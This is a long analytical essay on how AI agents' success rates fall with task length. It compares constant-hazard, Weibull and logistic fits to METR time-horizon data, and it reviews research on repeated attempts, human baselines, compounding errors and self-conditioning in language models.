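Only tasks much longer than an agent's horizon can distinguish the logistic curve from the half-life curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight times the horizon is about eight hours, and the original suite had 14 tasks at least that long. The logistic curve predicts one or two successes among them and the half-life model predicts none, a difference too small to show which fits better. Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

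Other figures from METR fit the predicted ratio less well. In Kwa and colleagues' study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons across the models. For GPT-5, METR reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, figures that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. The 80% horizon was therefore 0.18 times the 50% horizon, while the half-life model would have put it at 44 minutes. These ratios come from METR's fitted curves, not from direct counts of successes, so they depend partly on the choice of a logistic curve. Still, they all fall below the predicted ratio, which means that agents fail more of the short tasks than they would under an exponential with the same 50% point.

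One possible reason, which Ord had raised in advance, is that some tasks are riskier per minute than others. This bends the average curve just as mixing tasks with few and many decisions does. Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of two hours. The agent's average success falls to 80% at 6.5 minutes and to 50% at about 28 minutes, a ratio of 0.24, although the hazard rate is constant within every task. So a ratio below 0.32 is consistent with a constant rate for individual tasks, but it rules out using one half-life to predict an agent's success across the whole suite, which was much of the model's appeal.

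Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes, the half-life model predicts 91% success on 2-minute tasks and 25% on 30-minute tasks. If those tasks are about equally hard, the real drop must be much smaller. The risk of failure per minute of human work evidently varies across METR's suite.

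Ord also observed that in the 2025 data, 50% horizons doubled every 212 days and 80% horizons every 213. This match neither supports nor undermines the model. A hazard rate that halves every seven months would produce it, but so would any curve that keeps its shape while it stretches to longer tasks, as Ord acknowledged. In February 2026, Ord added a note to the online version of the essay saying that, in light of a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate.

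### Mistakes, obstacles and recovery

Ord tentatively took the constant hazard rate as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, as the multiplication rule assumes, and that the agents of 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Even a perfect fit would not establish the second part. Only unrepaired mistakes count towards the hazard rate, so an agent that makes few mistakes and repairs none can have the same curve as one that makes ten times as many and repairs nine out of ten. A researcher would have to read the traces to tell the two apart.

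METR's data also do not record when an attempt failed. Each task has one length, and each attempt gets one score at the end. The "hazard rate" therefore comes from comparing success rates on separate tasks of different lengths, such as one hour and two hours.

Repeated attempts at the same task are a better test of whether failures strike at random, like radioactive decay. If they did, an agent near its horizon should pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others. At 50% success, six independent attempts would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. They estimated from METR's fitted curves that, if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of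 repeated attempts would either all succeed or all fail, but 83% did.

So failure depends a lot on which task the agent gets. A constant hazard rate could still describe the average across tasks if each extra minute of human work had a fixed chance of containing something that a particular agent cannot do. The agent would then fail a long task because it met an obstacle, such as perhaps a tool it does not understand, rather than because it made a slip and failed to notice. Both explanations give the same curve, but they differ in what would help. Running the agent again or asking it to check its work might help with a slip, but would do little for an agent that lacks the necessary skill.

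Ord also compared agents with the people METR had hired. The people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people recover better from mistakes, which would explain the difference. But the human curve pools people of different ability, and the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the curve would flatten even if each person had a constant hazard rate. Separating the two explanations would require a curve for each person.

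Ord limited his claim to one suite of tasks, in which a program could score every task, no other agents were involved and limits on resources were loose. He meant the model as an approximation, a baseline against which to look for departures. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. The AI systems of 2025 failed some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds but easily did rote calculations that would take a person days, so no single half-life in human minutes could have described both.

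## Whether the failure rate falls on longer tasks

Ord's half-life model has one adjustable number, so it cannot reveal whether an agent's hazard rate changes with the length of the task. The Weibull curve has two and can. Reliability engineers use it both for parts that wear out and for parts that tend to fail when new:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ is the task length at which success has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(*k* − 1), where *k* is the shape parameter. At *k* = 1 the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to exponential decay. The rate rises with task length when *k* is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. At *k* = 0.6, for example, an agent's hazard rate is about 24% lower at two hours than at one.

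### Hamilton's reanalysis

Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026. Two weeks later, Ord reported the results in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and gave up the half-life hypothesis. Every model had a *k* below 1, which means its hazard rate falls as a task goes on, and most were near 0.6. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. For the people METR had hired, *k* was 0.37. Newer models had about the same *k* as older ones but a larger λ, which lowers the hazard rate by the same factor at every task length.

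Ord was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since any curve with an extra adjustable number fits at least as well as the simpler curve inside it. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the models all attempted the same tasks, and anything about the tasks that flattens the curve would flatten it for every model.

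The effect of *k* is easiest to see when the formula contains the 50% horizon, T50, in place of λ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

| Task length | k = 1 (half-life model) | k = 0.6 (typical AI model) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
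| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. At *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, compared with 0.32 at *k* = 1, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of it, compared with about 1/70. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the longest task it could do with 99% reliability would take a person 37 seconds at *k* = 0.6, compared with 10 minutes at *k* = 1. Hamilton's result is therefore encouraging for someone who wants an agent to attempt a huge project and can tolerate many failures, but not for someone who needs short tasks done reliably, such as processing invoices.

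Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. It had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a low *k* would produce, so Ord expected its *k* to be closer to the human one. Hamilton's estimate put it with the other AI models instead. Ord suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to infer much about its shape.

### Easy tasks and the choice of curve

METR's own tests support that suspicion. In a March 2026 METR research note, Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the usual logistic curve, including the Weibull, the Cauchy (which allows for many more failures on very easy tasks) and several methods that smooth the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2.

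Barry then tested how well each method predicted results that weren't used to fit it. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. Barry left out one family at a time, refitted the curve and compared its predictions with the results on the missing family. The best method was a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model. The Weibull and most of the other logistic versions were nearly as accurate, so the data give little reason to choose between them. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that a shared slope beats separate slopes, on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

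If a single slope shared by all models predicts better than a separate slope for each, then most of the apparent differences in shape between models are noise, perhaps including the one that puzzled Ord. But this doesn't settle what the common shape is, because Barry did not include a plain exponential curve among the alternatives and so did not directly compare a constant hazard rate with a falling one.

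The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a rough check on the half-life model. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, for which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon was a little over one hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. This appears to be the half-life model's worst failure so far.

Much of the apparent fall in the failure rate on longer tasks comes from a few failures on very easy tasks. METR fits its curve by maximum likelihood, which means finding the curve that makes the observed passes and fails as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing a total penalty. A failure on a task to which the curve gave even odds adds ln(2), or 0.69, to the penalty. A failure on a task to which it gave a 99.9% chance of success adds ln(1,000), or 6.9, ten times as much. Failures on very easy tasks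 therefore make the fitted curve shallower, with a lower predicted chance of success on easy tasks. A shallower curve also stays higher on long tasks, where there is little data to pull it down.

Barry demonstrated the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth.

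An agent that can do a day's work might still fail a five-minute task because it misreads the instructions or because the task is faulty. These failures have little to do with length. Suppose they affect 2% of attempts and the rest have a half-life of 12 hours. Success would then be 97.9% on one-minute tasks and 96.6% on fifteen-minute tasks, a small drop for a fifteenfold increase in length. A Weibull curve through those two points has a *k* of about 0.18. One could call this a falling hazard rate, since an agent that has understood the task is less likely to fail than one that has not started, but it is no evidence that failure is less likely in the sixth hour of a task than in the fifth.

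Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If a two-hour task is recorded as taking eight hours, an agent that completes it is credited with success on an eight-hour task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Barry tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the times, measuring how much the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction gave Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.17. Barry warns against relying on these figures because the extrapolation goes beyond the data.

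The ratio for earlier models was low partly because of a mistake in METR's code. Until March 2026, a penalty term made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR's original figures for GPT-5 gave a ratio of 0.18. The slope that Zhao fits to GPT-5's results on the same older suite of tasks implies 0.29, close to the half-life model's 0.32. On the newer suite, Zhao's slope implies 0.17. Both slopes are for GPT-5, so much of the curve's shape must come from the tasks.

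Fitting curves with no assumption except that success never rises with task length gives different results again. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, fitted such curves, called isotonic regressions, to 18 models. In Gulyas's figures, the 80% horizon is 0.38 of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Opus 4.5. A constant hazard rate would give a ratio of 0.32. Ten of the 18 models, including eight of the nine released in 2025, have higher ratios, so their success falls faster between the 80% and 50% horizons than it would under a constant hazard rate.

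The lowest ratios, from 0.05 to 0.18, belong to five models from 2024. Their 80% horizons are between 1.5 and 6 minutes and their 50% horizons between 8 minutes and an hour, so each model's two horizons span much of the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI, so success falls slowly there, which is a good explanation for the low ratios.

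Isotonic curves change in steps, and the point where one crosses 80% can jump when a few results change, so no single ratio is very reliable. Findings also differ on how well these curves predict. Gulyas reports an 8% smaller squared error than for the logistic curve, while isotonic regression was not among the best methods in Barry's test. The difference may come from how the two tests split the tasks. Barry held out whole families of tasks, and a flexible curve has an unfair advantage if close relatives of the test tasks stay in the training data. Still, the ratios for most recent models fall on one side of 0.32 with a logistic curve and on the other side without it, so this comparison can't be good evidence for a falling hazard rate.

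### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Even if perfect measurements showed that the hazard rate falls with task length across METR's suite, it would not follow that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant during each task, but its half-life is one hour on harder tasks and eight hours on easier ones. The table shows what happens if the agent attempts 1,000 tasks of each length, 500 harder and 500 easier.

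| Task length | Successes on 500 harder tasks | Successes on 500 easier tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 250 | 459 | 71% |
| 2 hours | 125 | 420 | 55% |
| 4 hours | 31 | 354 | 38% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 250 | 25% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 125 | 12.5% |

Increasing task length from zero to one hour eliminates 29% of the successes, while increasing it from seven to eight hours eliminates only about 9% of those that remain. The overall hazard rate falls by more than two thirds, even though the agent is exactly as likely to fail in its eighth hour on any given task as in its first. This happens because almost no successes are left on the harder tasks at eight hours, so the overall success rate then declines at about the rate for the easier ones.

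Overall success is 80% on tasks of 37 minutes and falls to 50% at about 2.4 hours, so the 80% horizon is 0.26 times the 50% horizon. At four times the 50% horizon, success is 22%. The half-life model predicts 6%, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 20%.

Real tasks do not come in two kinds, but the same thing happens when difficulty varies smoothly. If a task has hazard rate *r*, the chance of success at length *t* is e^(−rt). Suppose *r* varies between tasks according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape *a* and scale 1/b. Averaging e^(−rt) over that distribution gives

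S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

and an overall hazard rate of a/(b + t), which falls steadily as *t* grows. The average task has a hazard rate of a/b. When *a* is large, the tasks are nearly alike and the curve is close to an exponential. When *a* is 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 + t/b), which is the logistic curve that METR uses, with an 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's curve is therefore what a constant hazard rate looks like when tasks differ enough in difficulty.

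Demographers have known since the 1970s that a mixed population can behave this way. The frail die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if nobody becomes healthier. Zhao proves that constant hazard rates that vary from task to task can produce any Weibull curve with *k* at or below 1, and any logistic curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Zhao also simulated an agent whose hazard rate was constant within each task but varied with the task's difficulty, and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fitted *k* was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's typical value for real models.

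The overall hazard rate can fall even if the rate rises within every task. Zhao shows that if the overall curve has *k* = 0.6, the value within tasks could be 0.6 or anything higher, depending on how much the tasks vary. Hamilton's result therefore rules out only a *k* within tasks that is lower than the overall figure.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the difficulty of each METR task separately from its length and found a very wide spread. The estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, including the unusually hard ones. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

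Moss at first took METR's method to describe typical tasks, and concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons by an order of magnitude. METR's researchers replied that their curve pools all tasks of a given length, so the spread in difficulty already makes its slope shallower, and Moss conceded that the method does not describe typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had also built a model that allows for varied difficulty, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Part of the disagreement is over tasks that no person had completed under timed conditions. For these, Moss treated an expert's guess of how long the task would take as exact, so errors in the guesses counted as differences in difficulty, and the true spread is probably smaller than Moss's figures suggest. But nobody in the exchange doubted that the spread was large enough to affect the slope, and a spread that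 large undermines Ord's reading of Hamilton's result.

### Running the same task again

No amount of data could separate the two explanations if each task yields only a pass or a fail. A thousand more eight-hour tasks would give a more precise success rate at that length, but wouldn't show whether the agent succeeded on tasks that were easy throughout or on tasks that became easier towards the end.

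Repeated attempts at the same task show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the two-kind example, the agent completes 38% of four-hour tasks on a single attempt. If every four-hour task were equally hard, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 38% × 38% ≈ 15% of the time. In the example, both succeed 25% of the time, because the successes are concentrated on the easier tasks. The agent's success rate on a single attempt at eight-hour tasks is also 25%.

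If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to get through four hours twice as to get through eight hours once, whatever the kind of task. More generally, two attempts at length *t* are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at length 2*t*. If the hazard rate falls within tasks, the equivalent single task is longer than 2*t*, because the second half of a long task is safer than the first. If the rate rises, it is shorter. If survival within tasks follows a Weibull curve with shape parameter *k*, the equivalent length is 2^(1/k) times *t*.

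Zhao applied this test to METR's public results, including 41,629 attempts on the older suite and 24,008 on the newer one. No model showed a clearly falling hazard rate, and most of the strongest models showed a rising one. For GPT-5 on the older suite, the estimated *k* within tasks was about 3.3 (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 8), based only on pairs of attempts that METR had started at different times. For Opus 4.6 on the newer suite, it was about 1.8, with an interval that just included 1. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single attempt. A constant hazard rate within tasks would make it four times shorter.

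These figures reverse Hamilton's conclusion if several assumptions hold, but some of these are doubtful. The test assumes that attempts are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If a server problem spoils several attempts at once, they fail together for a reason other than difficulty, and *k* comes out too high. Comparing attempts from different batches reduces this risk, but only five of the ten strongest models on the newer suite had enough attempts to compare this way, and only three of those five then had intervals entirely above 1. The test also assumes that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones do, which nobody has established.

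The result is also sensitive to the human times. On the newer suite, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely above 1 when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

A more basic assumption is that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. METR's tasks are separate pieces of work, and no agent has attempted the same task at two lengths. A two-day machine learning project may be difficult from the first minute because it needs skills that a one-hour task does not. Zhao acknowledges that, without this assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that the difficulty of tasks for the agent grows faster than the time they take people.

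Obstacles that an agent can never get past, such as a tool it does not understand, would produce the same pattern. Its attempts at any one task would all succeed or all fail, and Zhao's method would show a very steeply rising hazard rate. This is literally correct, since the risk within the task jumps from zero to certainty at the obstacle. But the agent's earlier mistakes did not cause the jump, so a high *k* does not prove that errors build on each other.

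Researchers could get better data by scoring the same piece of work at several points. They could run an agent many times on a single eight-hour project and check its work at the points a person would reach after one, two, four and eight hours. If 80% of runs are still sound after the first hour and 80% of those survive the second, the hazard rate on that project is constant so far. If 90% of them survive the second, it has fallen. Every run faces the same project, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the drop. Zhao proposes this design, along with deliberately inserting errors to test whether the agent recovers. Researchers would have to record when each run failed as well as whether it did. It is not always easy to tell when a project went irretrievably wrong, but reading the traces carefully can help.

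### The gap between people and agents

Hamilton's most striking number may be the *k* of 0.37 for humans. Ord took it as a sign that some important difference between people and AI agents remains, in line with Ord's earlier suggestion that people recover better from their mistakes.

But the human curve pools people of different ability, which flattens it further, whereas each AI curve comes from METR's repeated runs of one system.

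Extending the two-kind example shows how much this matters. The tasks still have half-lives of one and eight hours, but half of the people now have four times these half-lives and the other half have a quarter of them. Each person still has a constant hazard rate on each task, and nobody is better at recovering late in a task than early. At eight times its 50% horizon, the group succeeds 17% of the time, compared with 9% for the single agent in the original example at eight times its own 50% horizon. The group's 80% horizon is 0.14 times its 50% horizon, compared with 0.26 times for the agent. Someone fitting Weibull curves would therefore get a much lower *k* for the people than for the agent, and might wrongly conclude that individual people get better at recovering as a task goes on.

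The size of the real effect is unknown because it depends on how much METR's contractors differ. Without fitting a curve to each person, researchers could pool several AI models of different strength and compare the pooled curve with the human one. They would also need to account for failed human attempts. A long task that everybody failed has no measured time, so an analysis restricted to measured times would omit it and make people look better on long tasks. Failed attempts also affect estimates of task length. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them in those estimates raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%.

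This affects forecasts that depend on where the two curves cross. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes measuring the longest task on which an AI model is at least as reliable as METR's human contractors. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post suggests that AI could reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

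Most of the extra speed comes from the difference in slopes. Suppose the 50% horizon of an AI model is *m* times the human one. With *k* = 0.6 for the model and 0.37 for people, the two Weibull curves cross at a length of m^2.6 times the human 50% horizon, since 0.6/(0.6 − 0.37) ≈ 2.6. Each doubling of the model's 50% horizon therefore multiplies the crossing point by about six, so if the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing point doubles every 2.6 months. (The post used logistic curves, so its exact figure differs.) If the real difference in *k* is smaller, the crossing point moves faster still. If there is no difference, the curves do not cross, and a model with a longer 50% horizon than people is more reliable than they are at every length. The crossing point is worth measuring, but at present any estimate of it magnifies errors in the difference in *k*, which is the least certain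 number in the analysis.

### How far away 99% reliability is

The choice between curves matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that, for the models Hamilton studied, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's logistic curve. Both curves fit the data about equally well, the logistic slightly better. The next table compares four curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The mixture has the same proportions as the two-kind example, and the logistic curve's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

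| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.9 hours | 6% | 10 minutes |
| Two kinds of task, constant rate on each | 3.1 hours | 22% | 8 minutes |
| Logistic | 3 hours | 20% | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 20% | 37 seconds |

The last three curves nearly agree for very long tasks, and two of them also nearly agree for short ones. The Weibull gives a much shorter 99% horizon because its hazard rate rises without limit as tasks get shorter. The agent in the last row has about a 0.1% chance of failing a task that takes a person one second. If the risk continued at that rate, the agent's half-life would be 10 minutes instead of 12 hours.

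Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but thinks the safer conclusion is that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. A sceptic might not find the Weibull's behaviour at very short task lengths obviously more plausible. If agents occasionally misread even trivial requests, a ceiling on reliability describes that more directly. Barry used a ceiling of 99.5% in one of METR's alternative curves, partly because research suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Adding this ceiling to a constant hazard rate would cut the 99% horizon in the first row from about 10 minutes to 5, and a ceiling of 98.9% would leave no 99% horizon, because the success rate would be below 99% at every task length.

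There is less disagreement about how fast the 99% horizon is growing than about how long it is. If *k* stays the same as models improve, as Hamilton found, the 99% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as often. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% have done so. The gap between the first and last rows, from 37 seconds to 10 minutes, is about four doublings, or roughly a year and a half of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR reported in January 2026.

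The reason the curve is flat also matters to people using an agent. In the mixture, the agent's 99% horizon is about 35 minutes on the easier kind of task and 4 minutes on the harder kind. A user who can tell the two kinds apart in advance can safely hand over easier tasks that are much longer than the overall horizon of 8 minutes. If every task instead has the same Weibull curve, sorting the tasks doesn't help.

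Short tasks are cheap to run, so researchers could narrow the range without waiting for better agents. If the agent in the table attempted 200 unrelated tasks that each take a person seven minutes, it would fail about eight according to the Weibull curve and about two according to the logistic curve. The tasks would have to be sound, because if 2% of them were faulty, that would add four failures.

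## How one error affects the next step

METR scores each task only as pass or fail, so its results don't show what an agent does after its first mistake. Other researchers have scored every step and found that mistakes often lead to more mistakes. Even so, long tasks that allow no mistakes need not go worse than the multiplication rule predicts.

### Correlated errors and flawless runs

The chance of a flawless run is always a product of success rates, even when the steps are not independent:

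P(no errors in n steps) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Here p₁ is the success rate on the first step, and each later rate is the success rate among runs with no errors so far. The multiplication rule is the special case in which all these rates are equal. Because the later rates exclude a run after its first error, any further errors in that run do not affect the product.

The table shows why more runs have no errors when errors cluster in the same runs, using the earlier example of ten steps that each go wrong in 5% of runs.

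| Pattern of errors | Success on step 1 | Success on step 2, if no errors so far | Success on step 10, if no errors so far | Flawless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| All in the same 5% of runs | 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Never two in one run | 95% | 94.7% | 90.9% | 50% |

If all the errors fall in the same runs, a run that gets through the first step is certain to get through the rest. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo, give the general theorem: wrongly assuming independence leads engineers to underestimate the reliability of a series system if its parts are "associated". Roughly, this means that success in some parts never makes success in others less likely. (It is a somewhat stronger condition than positive correlation between each pair.)

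An agent's errors are plausibly positively correlated. As *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) puts it, "a confused agent tends to stay confused". The paper gives this as one reason to expect performance to fall more than proportionally on longer tasks. But if the average error rate stays the same, an agent that stays confused concentrates its errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. Correlation can therefore make the results of long tasks more erratic without making flawless runs rarer.

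Correlation is not proof that errors don't compound. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests 19 models on subtasks that require an agent to call simulated web services, both separately and in chains. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate subtasks, so the multiplication rule predicts 35% success on a chain of 20. Its actual success rate was 72.7%. Across all the models, excluding two families of tasks that included chains no model ever passed, the rule predicted 41% and the actual rate was 74%. The paper concludes that length does not reduce success multiplicatively.

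The 74% success rate is still a product of the success rates on each subtask, and corresponds to an average of 98.5% per subtask among runs that were still on track, compared with about 96% if the subtasks were independent. Some of the difference comes from the grading. A chain is graded on its last subtask and on the earlier results that later subtasks need, so an agent can pass despite some mistakes that would have failed a separate subtask.

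The success rate per step also depends on which runs are counted. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong before its first error and 30% wrong afterward. About 37% of its 100-step runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) will have no errors. But by the hundredth step most runs contain an error, so average accuracy across all runs has fallen to 81%. Multiplying the average accuracies at all 100 steps would predict about four error-free runs in a million instead of 37%.

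### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues' main experiment tests the simplest kind of long task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and gives the new total without writing out any reasoning. The experiment gives the model both the facts and the plan, so any failure must come from mistakes in carrying out the plan.

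The experiment used four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and three sizes of Google's Gemma3. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

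If a model averages about 95.5% success per turn in runs with no earlier error, half of its runs will contain an error by turn 15. That rate is noticeably worse than the "nearly perfect" first turn, but the first turn is easier because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. From the second turn on, it also has to add. When Sinha and colleagues tested each skill separately, models stayed nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. They got slowly worse at keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much worse when they also had to look the numbers up.

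Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. Sinha and colleagues score each turn regardless of earlier mistakes, so a wrong total that the model carries forward does not count as a new error each time, and the fall in accuracy must come from fresh mistakes. This does not show that clean runs became more likely to go wrong, because the average includes runs that already had. A model like the one in the 100-step example would show the same decline with a constant error rate on clean runs.

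### Planting errors in the history

Fresh mistakes could become more common because the model's context, the text it reads before each answer, gets longer with every turn, or because that text contains more of the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history contains no errors, they attribute any drop in accuracy since the first turn to the longer context. If accuracy drops further as they add errors, the errors must be causing the additional drop, because the context length stays the same.

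Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a long list of wrong totals.

Larger models handled long histories better, but size did not prevent earlier errors from lowering accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as more errors were planted in it. This fits the proposed explanation, since larger models are generally better at picking up patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes.

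### Models that reason before answering

The Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when Sinha and colleagues turned on the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not stop the self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of likely text. The software also deleted their old reasoning after each turn, so they approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

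Reasoning also let models do far more steps within one turn. Without it, even the largest models in this test could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, 2025 models could add lists of up to 2,176 numbers (GPT-5), 432 (Claude 4 Sonnet), 384 (Grok 4) and 120 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) with at least 80% accuracy. By the multiplication rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini's to one in about 540. These rates count only uncorrected errors, because a reasoning model can fix a mistake before it gives its answer.

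Studies from 2026 of newer models on different tasks suggest that reasoning is a weaker protection than the Qwen3 result implies. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it themselves. Most models did markedly worse than they did without the wrong solutions. On a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88% on the same problems, but it fell from 91% to 85% on another contest. Gemini 3 Pro's largest drop with one wrong solution was about four points.

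Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts still resembled the rejected draft. However, the drafts came from other models, and a complete wrong solution to the current problem is probably more misleading than a wrong total from an earlier turn. The results therefore don't contradict those of Sinha and colleagues. They do show that errors in the context can mislead a model even when it reasons at length, although the strongest models are affected least.

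*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) also finds that the benefit depends on the task. On tests that reward step-by-step calculation, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

Deleting old reasoning can also do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short digital fingerprint. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers from one to the next, and a single wrong digit would ruin the result. When the model could see its earlier reasoning, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint got it right. When the software removed that reasoning, the success rate fell sharply.

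Pai and Xian contrast this 62% with the 14% that the multiplication rule gives for 99% accuracy per call. But another 71 runs on the same service looped, stopped early or were abandoned during development, and never produced a fingerprint. If all of them count as failures, the success rate is 20%, which is what a constant 99.2% accuracy per call would give. The experiment shows that a model can get through 196 dependent calls without an uncorrected error, but not that it does so more often than its accuracy per call would predict.

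### Longer contexts

A longer context, unlike self-conditioning, can cause a run's first error, so it lowers the chance of a flawless run. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models did between 13.9% and 85% worse on mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, although they could still find all the relevant information in it. Performance dropped similarly when that information came immediately before the question. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's own earlier output also lowers performance, even when it is irrelevant to the current problem, and proposes replacing that output with summaries.

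The largest models' near-perfect scores at turn 100 are therefore less reassuring than they look. A hundred turns of one word and one number probably fill only a few thousand tokens, and a coding agent can read that much in a single file.

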